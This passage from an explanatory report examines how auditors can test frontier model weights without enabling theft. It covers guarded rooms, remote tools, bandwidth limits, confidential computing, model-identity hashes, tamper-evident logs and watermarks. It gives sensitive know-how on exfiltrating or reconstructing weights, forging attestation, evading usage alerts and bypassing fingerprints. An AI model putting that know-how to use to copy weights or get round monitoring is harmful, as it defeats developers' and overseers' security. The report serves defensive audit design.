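| Remote white-box tools | The developer | Break into the developer's systems, or rebuild the model from the tools' results | Whatever the tools support | That the tools ran the requested test on the right model |
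| Confidential computing | One party can hold the machine and another the key | Defeat the chip, steal the key or get a malicious program approved | Approved programs | The chip's manufacturer and the approved software |
| Government facility | The government | Break into a state facility or recruit a cleared insider | Anything the hardware can run and the government permits | The government, and that the developer delivered the right weights |

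An audit can combine these. For example, an auditor could work in a guarded room and use tools that never display the weights.

### A copy on the auditor's machines

An auditor has the most freedom when it holds the weights itself. It can design a test and run it the same day without asking the developer, keep its questions secret, and repeat an experiment months later.

The main drawback of giving the auditor a copy is that thieves can attack it too, but the hardware is also expensive. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs two terabytes of memory just to run, or at least 11 specialised chips with 192 gigabytes each. A common way of fine-tuning every parameter uses about 16 bytes per parameter, which would take 16 terabytes, or 84 chips. Other methods need less memory because they train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, but an auditor who used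 only those could miss knowledge that full fine-tuning would restore. A small auditor would probably have to rent the chips from a cloud company, which would then also have to secure its staff and systems against thieves.

### The developer's premises

When auditors visit the developer to do their work, the weights stay behind the developer's own defences, so thieves don't gain a second, weaker target. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, who regularly try to recruit them. They are less sure that a developer could get visiting auditors to follow its security rules as reliably as its own staff do without legal backing.

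METR and Redwood Research tried a strict version of this arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters that each organisation sent one researcher. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises". They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The pilot lasted 16 weekdays, fewer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose for even the shallowest level of access.

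Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives more people longer-term access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest.

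Neither Reuters report states that raw weights were available. At Anthropic, the ban on seeing the architecture makes this unlikely, because the number and size of the tables in a weight file would reveal much of the design to anyone who opened it. Access like an employee's also need not include the weights, since a developer with good security keeps them away from most employees.

These terms may change. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that there were no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have. Access to code, documents and staff suits an auditor examining how a company works. The biology team would also need permission to fine-tune a copy of the model with its own data and learning rates, which neither report mentions.

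### A guarded room

In an opinion piece, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose holding AI audits in the kind of secure rooms that governments use for work with secret material, often called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Visitors hand over their phones and belongings at the door. The room blocks sound and radio signals, staff regularly search it for hidden devices, and armed guards protect it. Inside, the auditor could have full access to the model.

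A room with no outside connection would have to contain all the chips that run the model. For the trillion-parameter model, this means a small data centre with its own power and cooling. A private cable to the developer's data centre would be cheaper, but an attacker might exploit the cable or the machines at the other end.

Volkov and colleagues believe such rooms could be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, and suggest sharing existing rooms, but they give no cost figures. They also do not know how much the inconvenience would slow auditors down, and mention possibilities from a 20% loss of productivity to a tenfold one. With a tenfold loss, a 20-day audit would take 200 days, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

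Another, less strict proposal is a locked-down laptop with no USB ports or printer connection. The laptop would act only as a screen and keyboard for a system running elsewhere, and the developer could lock it remotely if it noticed suspicious activity. A thief could not copy files to a drive and would have to get the data out through the screen.

Even if the computer in the secure room has no USB port, someone could copy the weights from its screen. Writing down a trillion weights by hand, at one a second, would take about 32,000 years. But if a program displayed the weights as dense patterns and a hidden phone could reliably capture one megabyte a second, the phone could record a terabyte in less than 12 days. Banning phones from the room therefore matters as much as leaving out the USB port, and a developer can't enforce that ban in an auditor's home.

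### Remote white-box tools

An auditor can also run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was an early, limited example. Customers could upload training examples and use the altered model without receiving its weights.

Auditors can't run a test they have just invented through an interface that offers only a fixed set of tests. Casper and colleagues describe a more flexible arrangement that uses a mock model.

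1. The developer gives the auditor complete access to a mock version of the model and data.
2. The auditor writes its own test and corrects mistakes by running it on the mock version.
3. The auditor submits the finished code, and the developer's system runs it on the real model.
4. The system returns the results without the weights.

In the biology audit, the team could write its fine-tuning code using a small model with the same interface, but some problems would appear only at full size. For example, a learning rate that works for a model with eight billion parameters may be too high for one with a trillion, so the team would need to submit many versions. If the developer took a day to check each version, testing 30 combinations of data and learning rate one after another would take six working weeks. Automatic checks or permission to submit the whole set at once would make the method much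 more practical.

The results can still reveal weights. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying a list of values, x, by a table of weights, W, to get a new list, y = Wx. If x contains n values, n sufficiently different pairs of x and y are enough in principle to calculate every number in W. With 16,000 values in each list, an auditor would need x and y for only 16,000 word fragments, or about 12,000 words of text. Rounding makes the calculation less exact, and a thief would have to repeat it for every table.

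Casper and colleagues say that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop someone from reconstructing a model. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief much, while the products of weights and activations might allow reconstruction. They propose letting developers challenge a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. If the developer could simply refuse, it could block the most informative tests by calling them security risks.

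White-box tools also make it harder to keep the architecture secret. A full set of activations shows how many layers the model has and how wide they are. The developer could let the auditor's code analyse the activations on the server and return only a summary, such as how accurately a probe detects biology knowledge. But the auditor would then have less raw evidence for checking whether the analysis worked.

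### Limits on outgoing data

RAND lists limits on outgoing data for SL4. These limits work because the weights a thief would have to copy out are far larger than the text and scores an auditor usually takes away.

If the trillion-parameter model used one byte per parameter instead of two, the file would be one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or about 93 days at one megabit per second. The table gives the times for other sizes.

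| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| All weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| All weights, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| All weights, a quarter of a byte each | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| A tenth of the weights, one byte each | 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 9 days |

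Compression can therefore remove much of the safety margin. The smallest complete copy in the table would probably be noticeably less capable than the original model, though a thief might accept that. The thief would also have to compress the file inside the protected system, which gives someone another chance to notice.

The risk from a stolen partial copy is harder to judge than the risk from a full one, because it depends on which weights are missing. A random tenth of the weights would be almost useless, because a normal reply depends on every layer of the model. But some large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some blocks of weights to process each word fragment. A thief interested in biology might leave out blocks that rarely contribute to answers about the subject, then repair the remaining model with further training.

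Some small files are dangerous too. Suppose the biology team restored the removed knowledge with an add-on a thousandth the size of the model. At one byte per number, the add-on would be one gigabyte, and a thief could copy it in 2.2 hours even at one megabit per second, so the limit on transfer speed gives it little protection. The add-on would be useless without the main model, but someone who had already stolen the unlearned weights could use it to restore the hazardous knowledge. The team should store it only on the protected machines and delete it when it is no longer needed.

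The limit slows a theft but does not stop it by itself, so its value depends on how quickly people notice and react. In METR's March incident, a thief used a stolen key for three weeks. At one megabit per second, that is long enough to copy about 227 gigabytes, which is less than a quarter of the one-terabyte file but about 90% of the smallest complete copy. The developer could choose a lower limit, or set an alarm for any day when an unusually large amount of data leaves.

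The limit should also apply to the combined traffic of all the machines. If ten servers were each allowed one megabit per second, a thief who controlled them all could copy out a terabyte in about nine days. Enforcing the limit with a separate hardware device is safer than using a setting on the servers, because an intruder with administrator rights could change the setting. The building needs its own controls, because a network limit can't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

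One megabit per second is roughly 20,000 English words each second, which is plenty for written answers but far too little for raw activations. A model with 100 layers that produced 16,000 two-byte values in each would generate 3.2 megabytes per word fragment. Exporting the activations for 1,000 questions of 100 fragments each would take about 30 days. As with gradients, the auditor would have to analyse the activations where the model runs.

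The bandwidth limit also slows a thief who tries to calculate the weights from activations, because the values needed take up about as much space as the weights. It works less well against distillation, because a day at one megabit per second is enough to export well over a billion words, and a model trained to imitate the original could learn a lot from far fewer. The developer therefore also needs to limit the number of requests, while allowing enough for a thorough audit.

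### How confidential computing works

Encryption normally protects model weights on a disk or during a transfer, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine might then be able to copy them. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a hardware-protected area called a trusted execution environment.

In the biology audit, it could work as follows.

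1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file on the machine. It keeps the decryption key on a separate computer, the key server.
2. When the machine starts, a security chip calculates a hash of each piece of software before it runs. A hash is a short string of characters that a formula calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file gives a completely different string. The chip combines each new hash with the previous result, so the final value depends on all the software and the order in which it started.
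3. The key server sends the machine a random number. The security chip signs this number and the final value with a private key that should never leave the chip. This signed statement of which software is running is called remote attestation. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old statement.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the value with a list of approved software. If they match, it releases the decryption key.
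5. The approved software decrypts the weights in the protected area, runs the auditor's test and sends out only the permitted results.

The auditor could then keep the machine in its own building without being able to read the weights. The same method could protect the auditor's test questions. If the machine were in the developer's data centre, the auditor could encrypt the questions and release the key only to software that would not show them to the developer.

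Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for running Claude in which most of the system is untrusted and handles only encrypted data. A small program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them to an accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. The loader runs on a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build system has signed. Because the loader is small, reviewers have less code to check.

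That approval rule is a problem for audits because the biology team's fine-tuning code is also a program, so Anthropic's engineers would decide whether it could run. If the developer approved every program automatically, a dishonest auditor could submit one that hid weights in its results. The two sides could instead agree on a general fine-tuning program beforehand and let the auditor choose the data and learning rate. Anthropic says it is also exploring letting other parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers. An independent body could then approve an auditor's program on terms that neither side controlled.

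### Weaknesses of confidential computing

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. Methods for sharing encrypted memory between the main processor and an accelerator were also not yet well established. Anthropic planned to keep working on these gaps and meanwhile rely on its computing providers to protect the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. The weights would therefore be safer from many kinds of intruder, but their security would still depend partly on those providers.

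An attacker with physical access to the hardware has more options. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device built for less than $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for attestation. With an attestation key, an attacker could forge a statement that a machine was running approved software and get a key server to send that machine the decryption key.

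This is a serious problem for confidential computing on an auditor's premises, where a dishonest employee could have hours alone with the machine. It matters less in a locked data centre with cameras and guards. Confidential computing is therefore useful alongside physical security but a poor replacement for it.

Attestation also shows only which software is running. If the approved program has a bug that leaks weights, attestation will still succeed. Every party would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who reviewed the code, even in a future where no party needs to trust another with its confidential information. Irregular, which wrote the underlying paper with Anthropic, describes such a future.

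Little public evidence shows how well this would work for an audit at frontier scale. Anthropic called its design a sketch and said it was too soon to predict how the work would turn into specific features. The design covers sending prompts to a model and receiving replies, not fine-tuning it or studying its gradients. A trillion-parameter model would have to be spread across many accelerators, so the links between them would need protection too. No developer appears to have publicly demonstrated a white-box audit of a frontier model on such hardware.

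Anthropic suggests that the loader might later enforce a further limit on outgoing data. This combination is promising for audits because a thief who got a malicious program approved would still face the data limit, and one with a fast connection would still have to decrypt the weights.

### A government facility

A government could hold the weights on its own isolated machines and let its staff or approved private auditors test them there. It may already have guarded buildings, employees with security clearances, and help from intelligence agencies that understand how other states attack. A private auditor would have to build or buy most of this for an SL4 system.

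Governments already test frontier models, but they may not hold the weights. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the two agencies and says the US agency received early access to ChatGPT Agent. It does not mention handing over weights, and early access could have meant an account on OpenAI's servers.

A closer precedent comes from outside auditing. In January 2025, OpenAI announced plans to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientific and national security research. The case does not show how an audit would go, but it suggests that a developer may agree to run a leading model on a government machine when it trusts the facility and has a reason to cooperate.

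A facility that held models from several developers would be an especially attractive target, since one break-in could expose them all. The government might also want to use the models for its own purposes. It could promise not to, but a private auditor would struggle to check what happened on a classified network. A foreign developer might refuse to send its model there. These problems would be smaller if the facility deleted each model after its audit and used a key server that it did not control.

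### When the developer supplies the machine

Keeping the weights with the developer protects them from the auditor's mistakes, but it also lets the company being audited control the systems used to test its model. A dishonest developer could read the biology team's questions in advance and train the model to fail them. It could also secretly lower the learning rate, remove the most useful training examples or substitute another model. An honest developer could produce the same false result by accidentally leaving a filter on.

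Auditors already rely on developers' word to some extent. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) says OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. Written answers are useful because a developer that lies in them takes a risk it would not take by staying silent, but they don't enable an auditor to detect the lie.

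Later work gave METR more information but did not remove this dependence. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that one of METR's 2026 assessments used employee interviews and internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have even less information, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

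The biology team could run its own checks on a machine it did not control. It could fine-tune the model on invented, harmless facts, such as the population of an imaginary town. If the model could not answer questions about the town afterwards, the fine-tuning tool was not working properly. The team could also run its code on an openly available model with known results, such as the small Llama model on which Che and colleagues' tampering undid much of RMU's unlearning. If the same attack barely changed that model's score when run with the developer's tools, the team should not trust those tools on the larger model.

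These controls catch mistakes well but are less reliable against a developer determined to cheat, who could let the harmless fine-tuning proceed normally and interfere only with the biology data. To make that harder, the team could mix control questions and real ones in the same batch and ask to watch the developer's engineers load the software. A neutral machine with attestation would be better, because the developer could not quietly change the approved program between tests.

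### Is the tested model the deployed model?

An audit is of little use to the public if the developer sells a different model from the one the auditor tested. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, but released a different version. LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters.

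In the biology audit, the developer would have a reason to switch models. Heavy unlearning can damage a model's knowledge of related subjects, such as ordinary medicine. The developer could pass the audit with a heavily unlearned version and sell a more useful one that still contained the hazardous knowledge.

A cryptographic hash can help prevent this. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight would change the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer could give the auditor the hash of the model it planned to release. The auditor would then check that the test machine had loaded a file with that hash, and later check the machines serving customers in the same way.

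The auditor has to know that the hash came from the weights that were loaded, because a dishonest developer could calculate the hash of one file and load another. The safest solution is for the attested software to calculate the hash itself as it loads the weights and include the result in its signed statement. Without confidential computing, an auditor could watch the weights being hashed and loaded in the data centre, though this would cover only the machines the auditor saw that day.

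Legitimate changes also complicate hash checks. A developer may store the weights at lower precision to reduce costs, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. It may also use several versions at once or update the model every few weeks. The auditor could keep a list of approved hashes and require a short test for each addition. The list should also cover the filters and the model's standing instructions, because these can alter its answers without changing any weights.

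An auditor with no access to the production machines can compare the released model's behaviour with that of the model it audited. During the audit, the auditor records many answers to a secret set of questions. After the release, it asks the same questions through an ordinary customer account and looks for statistical differences. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a test of this kind on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the original weights.

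Such a test can reveal a substitution, but not whether the replacement is a harmlessly compressed version or an entirely different model. A match does not prove that the weights are the same, since two models could answer ordinary questions alike but differ in how easily fine-tuning restores the biology knowledge. The team should therefore use hashes to establish which weights it audited and behavioural tests to check the public service regularly.

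### Do auditors ever need to hold the weights?

Casper and colleagues' analysis supports the view that auditors don't need to hold the weights to run today's tests. If the biology team can choose its data and learning rates, see enough of the results and verify which model it is testing, keeping a copy in its own office would add risk and very little evidence.

That condition is hard to meet. Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box pilot on a closed model as of January 2026, and the public accounts of the later OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements do not describe one. A developer can't justify refusing an auditor a copy by pointing to tools that have only been proposed. Until a developer offers suitable tools, a guarded room on its premises is probably the best option for the biology audit, because it allows full access without creating a second site to defend.

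Keeping the weights outside the developer is easier to justify when the auditor has reason to suspect fraud. If a former employee alleged that the developer had rigged earlier tests, the auditor could not rely on the developer's machines. Even then, a neutral or government facility would usually be safer than the auditor's own office, provided that it gave the auditor enough freedom to investigate.

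The other difficult case is a test that nobody has invented yet. In 2030, a new technique might recover knowledge that every method available in 2026 missed. By then the developer might have deleted the old model, gone out of business or lost interest in helping.

One option is to leave an encrypted copy of the weights with a third party and record its hash at the time of the audit. The developer could split the decryption key into three parts, any two of which can rebuild it, then keep one and give the others to the auditor and a court. The auditor could then reopen the investigation with the court's approval even if the developer refused. A thief would need the encrypted file and at least two parts of the key. If each holder had an independent 2% chance of losing its part in a given year, the chance of at least two losing theirs that year would be about 0.12%.

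## What should be recorded of auditors' work, and who may see the records?

Access limits and approval rules restrict what people can do with a model. A log records what people and programs do on a computer system, so that someone else can review it later. An audit's log is unusually sensitive because it also describes the test, which auditors have good reasons to hide from the developer.

### What a useful log contains

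In the biology audit, an investigator should be able to reconstruct each session from login to logout. The table gives examples of what the log would need to include. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model.

| What the log records | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who logged in | Researcher 4, with hardware key 17, from workstation B at 09:02 | Whether someone used the account from an unexpected device |
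| Which checkpoint they opened | The unlearned model, identified by its hash | Whether they opened a version outside the audit's scope |
| Which jobs ran | Fine-tuning job 212, with 128 examples and 16 steps | Whether every job belonged to a planned test |
| What data left | 3 megabytes of scores, sent to the results server | Whether the session could have carried out the weights |
| When access ended | Account closed at 18:00 on the last day | Whether anyone could still get in after the audit |

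If the auditor has custody of the weights, the log also has to cover every copy. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), developers should keep a secure registry of all devices and locations that store an unreleased model's weights, and have an alert for whenever someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage. An auditor could keep the same kind of registry, including backups and drives it has destroyed.

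Logs serve three purposes, each with different requirements. One is to stop a theft in progress. For this, the system needs only a few facts, such as the account, the destination and the size of the transfer, but it has to act on them within minutes.

Tracing a theft depends on how detailed the records are and how long they are kept. If the weights appeared online ten months after the audit, a log that the auditor deleted after 90 days would not help. Investigators also need the affected machines. After its March incident, METR copied the disks of the compromised server and the researcher's laptop before wiping the laptop.

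The third purpose is to defend an innocent auditor, which requires a complete log that both sides trust. Suppose the two-terabyte file leaks and the developer blames the biology team. If the log covers every route out of the test machines, and the team's sessions sent out only 40 megabytes in total, the weights did not leave through those sessions. The developer should keep equally good records of its own staff. Otherwise the auditor may look suspicious only because nobody recorded anyone else.

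A log is less convincing if only one side holds it, because the auditor could edit its own records and the developer could leave things out, even by accident. METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI's records when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps.

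### Why alerts on heavy use can fail

The simplest automatic alert warns staff when an account moves or uses an unusual amount of data. This works well against someone copying all the weights. If the biology team normally takes away 300 megabytes of answers and scores a day, two terabytes of weights is more than 6,000 times that amount.

An alert on daily request volume works much less well against someone misusing the team's account, because audits send many requests and the number varies widely from day to day. Suppose the team sends 20,000 requests on a quiet day and 300,000 on a busy one, so the developer sets the alert at 400,000. A thief who added 50,000 requests a day would never trigger it, and after three weeks would have more than a million replies. If the developer lowered the threshold to 250,000, the team's own busy days would trigger the alert, and staff would learn to ignore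 it.

METR had a similar problem when it overlooked the theft of its key for three weeks. It has since begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys and has tried to eliminate what it calls "noise" alerts.

A better alert compares activity with the audit's plan. The team gives each job a number and attaches it to every request. The system warns staff about even a single request without a valid number. A thief who took over a researcher's session might copy a valid number, so the system should also check that each job stays close to its expected size. The team can also plant a decoy, such as a file with a tempting name that no job needs. Anyone who opens it triggers an alert, however little data they take.

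### How to detect a changed log

An intruder with enough control over a system can delete evidence of the intrusion from its log. A tamper-evident log lets others detect the deletion but does not prevent it. The log uses the same kind of hash that can identify a file of weights.

1. The logging program writes the first entry, such as "Researcher 4 logged in at 09:02", and calculates its hash.
2. It puts that hash into the second entry, then calculates a hash of the whole second entry, including the first hash.
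3. It continues in the same way, so each new hash depends on every earlier entry. In symbols, hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to the auditor, the developer and an outside organisation.

If an intruder later changes the second entry, its hash no longer matches the one inside the third. The intruder could recalculate all the later hashes to hide this, but the final hash would then differ from the copies held elsewhere. An intruder who controls only the logging machine cannot change those copies.

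An intruder could still rewrite everything logged since the last hourly hash, and no one could prove it. The hashes also cannot reveal events that the logging program never recorded or entries that were false from the start. The program should therefore run on a separate machine that neither the researchers nor their AI agents can control.

Websites already depend on a large system of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. Its public logs list the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and hashes make later changes to the logs detectable. But anyone can read the entries, and METR thinks its attacker in March may have used them to find the researcher's exposed site.

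An audit log can avoid that problem because the parties need to exchange only the hashes. The developer could hold the latest hash for years without being able to read any entries. If a dispute arose, the developer could use the hash to check that the log it received was the original.

### Marking each copy of the weights

Logs cannot help much once the weights have left the machines that the logs cover. If several organisations hold copies, the developer can put a different hidden pattern in each copy, then look for the pattern in a leaked copy to find out whose it was.

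A bit is a choice between 0 and 1, so five bits have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, enough to distinguish 32 holders in principle. The developer could choose five places in the model and prepare two versions of each that work equally well. Holder 19 would get the pattern 10011, which is 19 in binary, and holder 12 would get 01100.

In practice, five bits are far too few. If all 32 patterns are assigned, any pattern an investigator reads will point to a holder, even if damage has scrambled it. Holders could also work together to frame someone else. Holders 12 and 19 have different versions in all five places, so they could mix their copies to produce any pattern, including holder 5's, 00101. With 40 bits, the chance that a random pattern would match one of 32 holders falls to about one in 34 billion, but the developer would still need a code designed to withstand mixing.

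Research from 2025 suggests that marks can survive ordinary changes to a model but not a determined attack. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, by Anshul Nasery and colleagues, describes training a model to give secret replies to secret prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 24,576 such pairs without making it less useful, and the pairs persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* proposes placing a separate mark for each user directly in the weights. It reports that the marks withstood fine-tuning, compression and attempts by users to combine their copies.

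Later in 2025, Nasery and a partly different group reported in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that they had completely bypassed the ownership check for all ten published schemes they attacked, while keeping the models useful. A thief who runs a stolen model privately can avoid the check even more easily by never letting an investigator query the model. The experiments used models far smaller than one with a trillion parameters, so it is unclear how well any of these marks would work in the biology audit.

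Marking also makes it harder to check that the auditor has the right model. Each marked copy has its own hash, so someone has to confirm that the marks are the only difference between the auditor's copy and the released model.

Even a perfect mark would identify only the copy. It could not show whether the auditor leaked it, a hacker stole it, or someone at the developer leaked a duplicate. A third party should therefore create the marked copies, and the developer should not keep duplicates. If the auditor works on the developer's servers and never receives the weights, there is no separate copy to mark. Hurel and colleagues recommend watermarking the model's outputs, a different measure that might help a developer recognise text collected to train an imitation.

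### The dispute over who reads the log

A developer that reads the biology team's log gets the team's test questions, fine-tuning data and the settings that worked, and could prepare its next model for the same test. Records pose an even greater risk to an embedded evaluator, because logs of messages, meetings and door badge use could reveal which employee spoke to the team before it made a damaging discovery.

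But a developer that cannot read any of the records depends on the auditor to notice and report a thief on the auditor's own staff. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for reviewing patterns in auditors' queries to catch anyone trying to reconstruct the model. Developers that sign the EU code, however, promise not to undermine outside evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the evaluators expressly agree.

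Counting requests without keeping their text might satisfy both, but it would be a weak way to detect distillation, because honest audits also send very large numbers of prompts.

Several developers say they already avoid recording the content of evaluators' work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) collected companies' statements, many of them from survey answers. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they neither logged nor retained evaluators' inputs and outputs. Anthropic said outside evaluators used settings that prevented it from storing content, while OpenAI offered this on request when technically feasible. Google DeepMind and xAI also capped how much evaluators could use their models, so they presumably still counted requests or words.

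These are companies' descriptions of their own behaviour, and an evaluator cannot easily confirm that a developer has kept no copy. They also concern access through an interface. An evaluator's prompt history does not contain the model's weights, so not recording prompts creates much less security risk than not recording what happens to a weight file.

The European Commission has stronger powers when it evaluates a model itself or appoints experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to weights and require the developer to disable logging that could track the Commission's access. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

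The Commission may disable logging only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. It could therefore hide its questions from the developer but leave on an alarm for large transfers. If it switched off the alarm too, a thief who had taken over an expert's account could copy the weights when the developer was least able to notice.

### Developers' staff in the room

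Reuters reported in October 2026 that developers had also considered having their own employees watch embedded teams at work. This was still a proposal, although OpenAI had already used escorts when METR and Redwood visited.

Their reason is that they fear leaks to rivals. Logs do little to prevent such leaks because they do not record what someone overhears, remembers or photographs. An observer might see someone take out a phone, and evaluators might be more careful if they knew they were being watched.

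To protect their independence, evaluators published a letter in September setting out minimum conditions for their work. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and more than 200 researchers have signed the letter. A company observer could make these conditions harder to secure. The observer would learn which problem the team was pursuing before it had enough evidence to publish, and employees might speak less frankly in front of a colleague who was taking notes.

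Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it has previously worked with control their own methods. But an observer could still read a team's questions as it works, even if the team is completely free to choose them. A person familiar with earlier audits also told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers consider crucial intellectual property. An observer might therefore have an honest reason to intervene just when the team reaches the most important evidence.

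One compromise would be to use observers from the developer's security department and forbid them to discuss the audit with the people who train the model. They could watch for phones and drives from a place where they could not read the screens, and leave during interviews with employees. Auditors could still memorise secrets, but letting observers read the screens would not prevent that either.

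### Ways to share the records

The two sides do not have to choose between showing the developer everything and showing it nothing. The table compares the main alternatives.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | Main weakness | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only data flows | Accounts, times, destinations and amounts | Misses small but dangerous leaks | Probably in part, where developers cap use without storing prompts |
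| Delay disclosure | The full log, months later | Cannot stop a theft; exposes questions the auditor wants to reuse | No public example in frontier AI audits |
| Neutral log holder | Only what the holder passes on | The holder may react slowly or lose the log itself | No public example in frontier AI audits |
| Release after an incident | Relevant entries once a leak is suspected | The sides may disagree about what counts as an incident | No public example in frontier AI audits |
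| Encrypt both sides' secrets during the test | The agreed results | Hard to set up, and so far limited to small tests | Yes, in a 2026 pilot |

Delayed disclosure works best when the auditor has plenty of replacement questions. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, keeps reserve prompts for its AILuminate safety tests so it can rotate them. An auditor that never reuses a set of questions could eventually show it to the developer with little harm, but the developer would still learn the auditor's method.

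A neutral holder could combine several of these arrangements by keeping the detailed log encrypted and releasing entries only after a specific event, such as weights appearing online or an unexplained transfer above an agreed size. It should release only the entries for the accounts and dates under suspicion, and tell the auditor when it does. Without such limits, a developer could obtain the test by reporting a vague security concern.

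Cockpit voice recorders are a useful precedent. They run on every airline flight, but investigators normally listen to the recordings only after an accident or serious incident, and US law bars the investigating agency from releasing the audio to the public. Pilots can therefore work without their employers routinely reviewing everything they say. An AI audit whose logs were normally left unopened would still need automatic alerts, because reviewing a log after a theft is too late to prevent it.

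The 2026 pilot went further by using technical safeguards to keep the developer from reading the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive Google model, with unused AILuminate prompts. The encrypted prompts and weights were loaded onto a machine that used confidential computing. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and it gave Google a confidential report. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in a separate test with its own private questions.

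Each side also had code it did not want the other to read. The designers therefore split the code into small pieces and let the secret pieces call only approved functions, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could then approve code it could not read, because that code had no way to send out the prompts.

The pilot did not fully achieve this design. Nobody could inspect or restrict all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The designers estimated the computing overhead at below 5%, based on measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia, but found that legal agreements and code review took considerable effort. The model also fitted on one chip and the test involved only prompts, whereas the biology audit needs many chips and extensive fine-tuning.

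### The biology audit's log

A complete log of the biology audit would be dangerous, even if its release were delayed, because it would contain the questions about hazardous biology, the texts that restored the knowledge and the altered model's answers.

The team could instead log a hash of each question. It would have to add random characters to each question before hashing it, because WMDP-Bio is public and the developer could otherwise hash every question in it and look for matches. In a dispute, the team could reveal a question and its random characters to an investigator, who would check that they produce the recorded hash.

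The developer's security staff would receive live information about accounts, job numbers and outgoing data, and could cut off a suspicious transfer immediately. They should see hourly totals where possible, because the length of each job might reveal how many learning rates the auditors had tried. A neutral party would keep the more detailed records.

This still leaves one serious gap, because a thief who got into the team's account might want only 50 answers from the model with restored knowledge, and those would be lost among thousands of legitimate ones. The team could register the hashes of its planned questions in advance and have the system block any others. Auditors also need to improvise, so the team could allow unplanned sessions if a second member approved each one and stayed until it ended.

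The questions and answers should stay encrypted on the team's isolated machines, and the team should delete them once the period for challenging the audit's result has passed. The neutral holder can keep the times, accounts, transfer sizes and hashes for much longer, since they would help investigators trace a theft and contain little information about biology that a thief could learn.

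## What do confidentiality agreements protect, and what do they keep from the public?

An auditor could describe a developer's training recipe to someone else even if isolated machines and data limits stop it from taking the weights. To prevent this, the developer relies on a confidentiality agreement, a contract in which the auditor promises to use what it learns only for the audit and not to pass it on. The same promise can stop the auditor from telling the public what it found.

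### Why a developer needs an agreement

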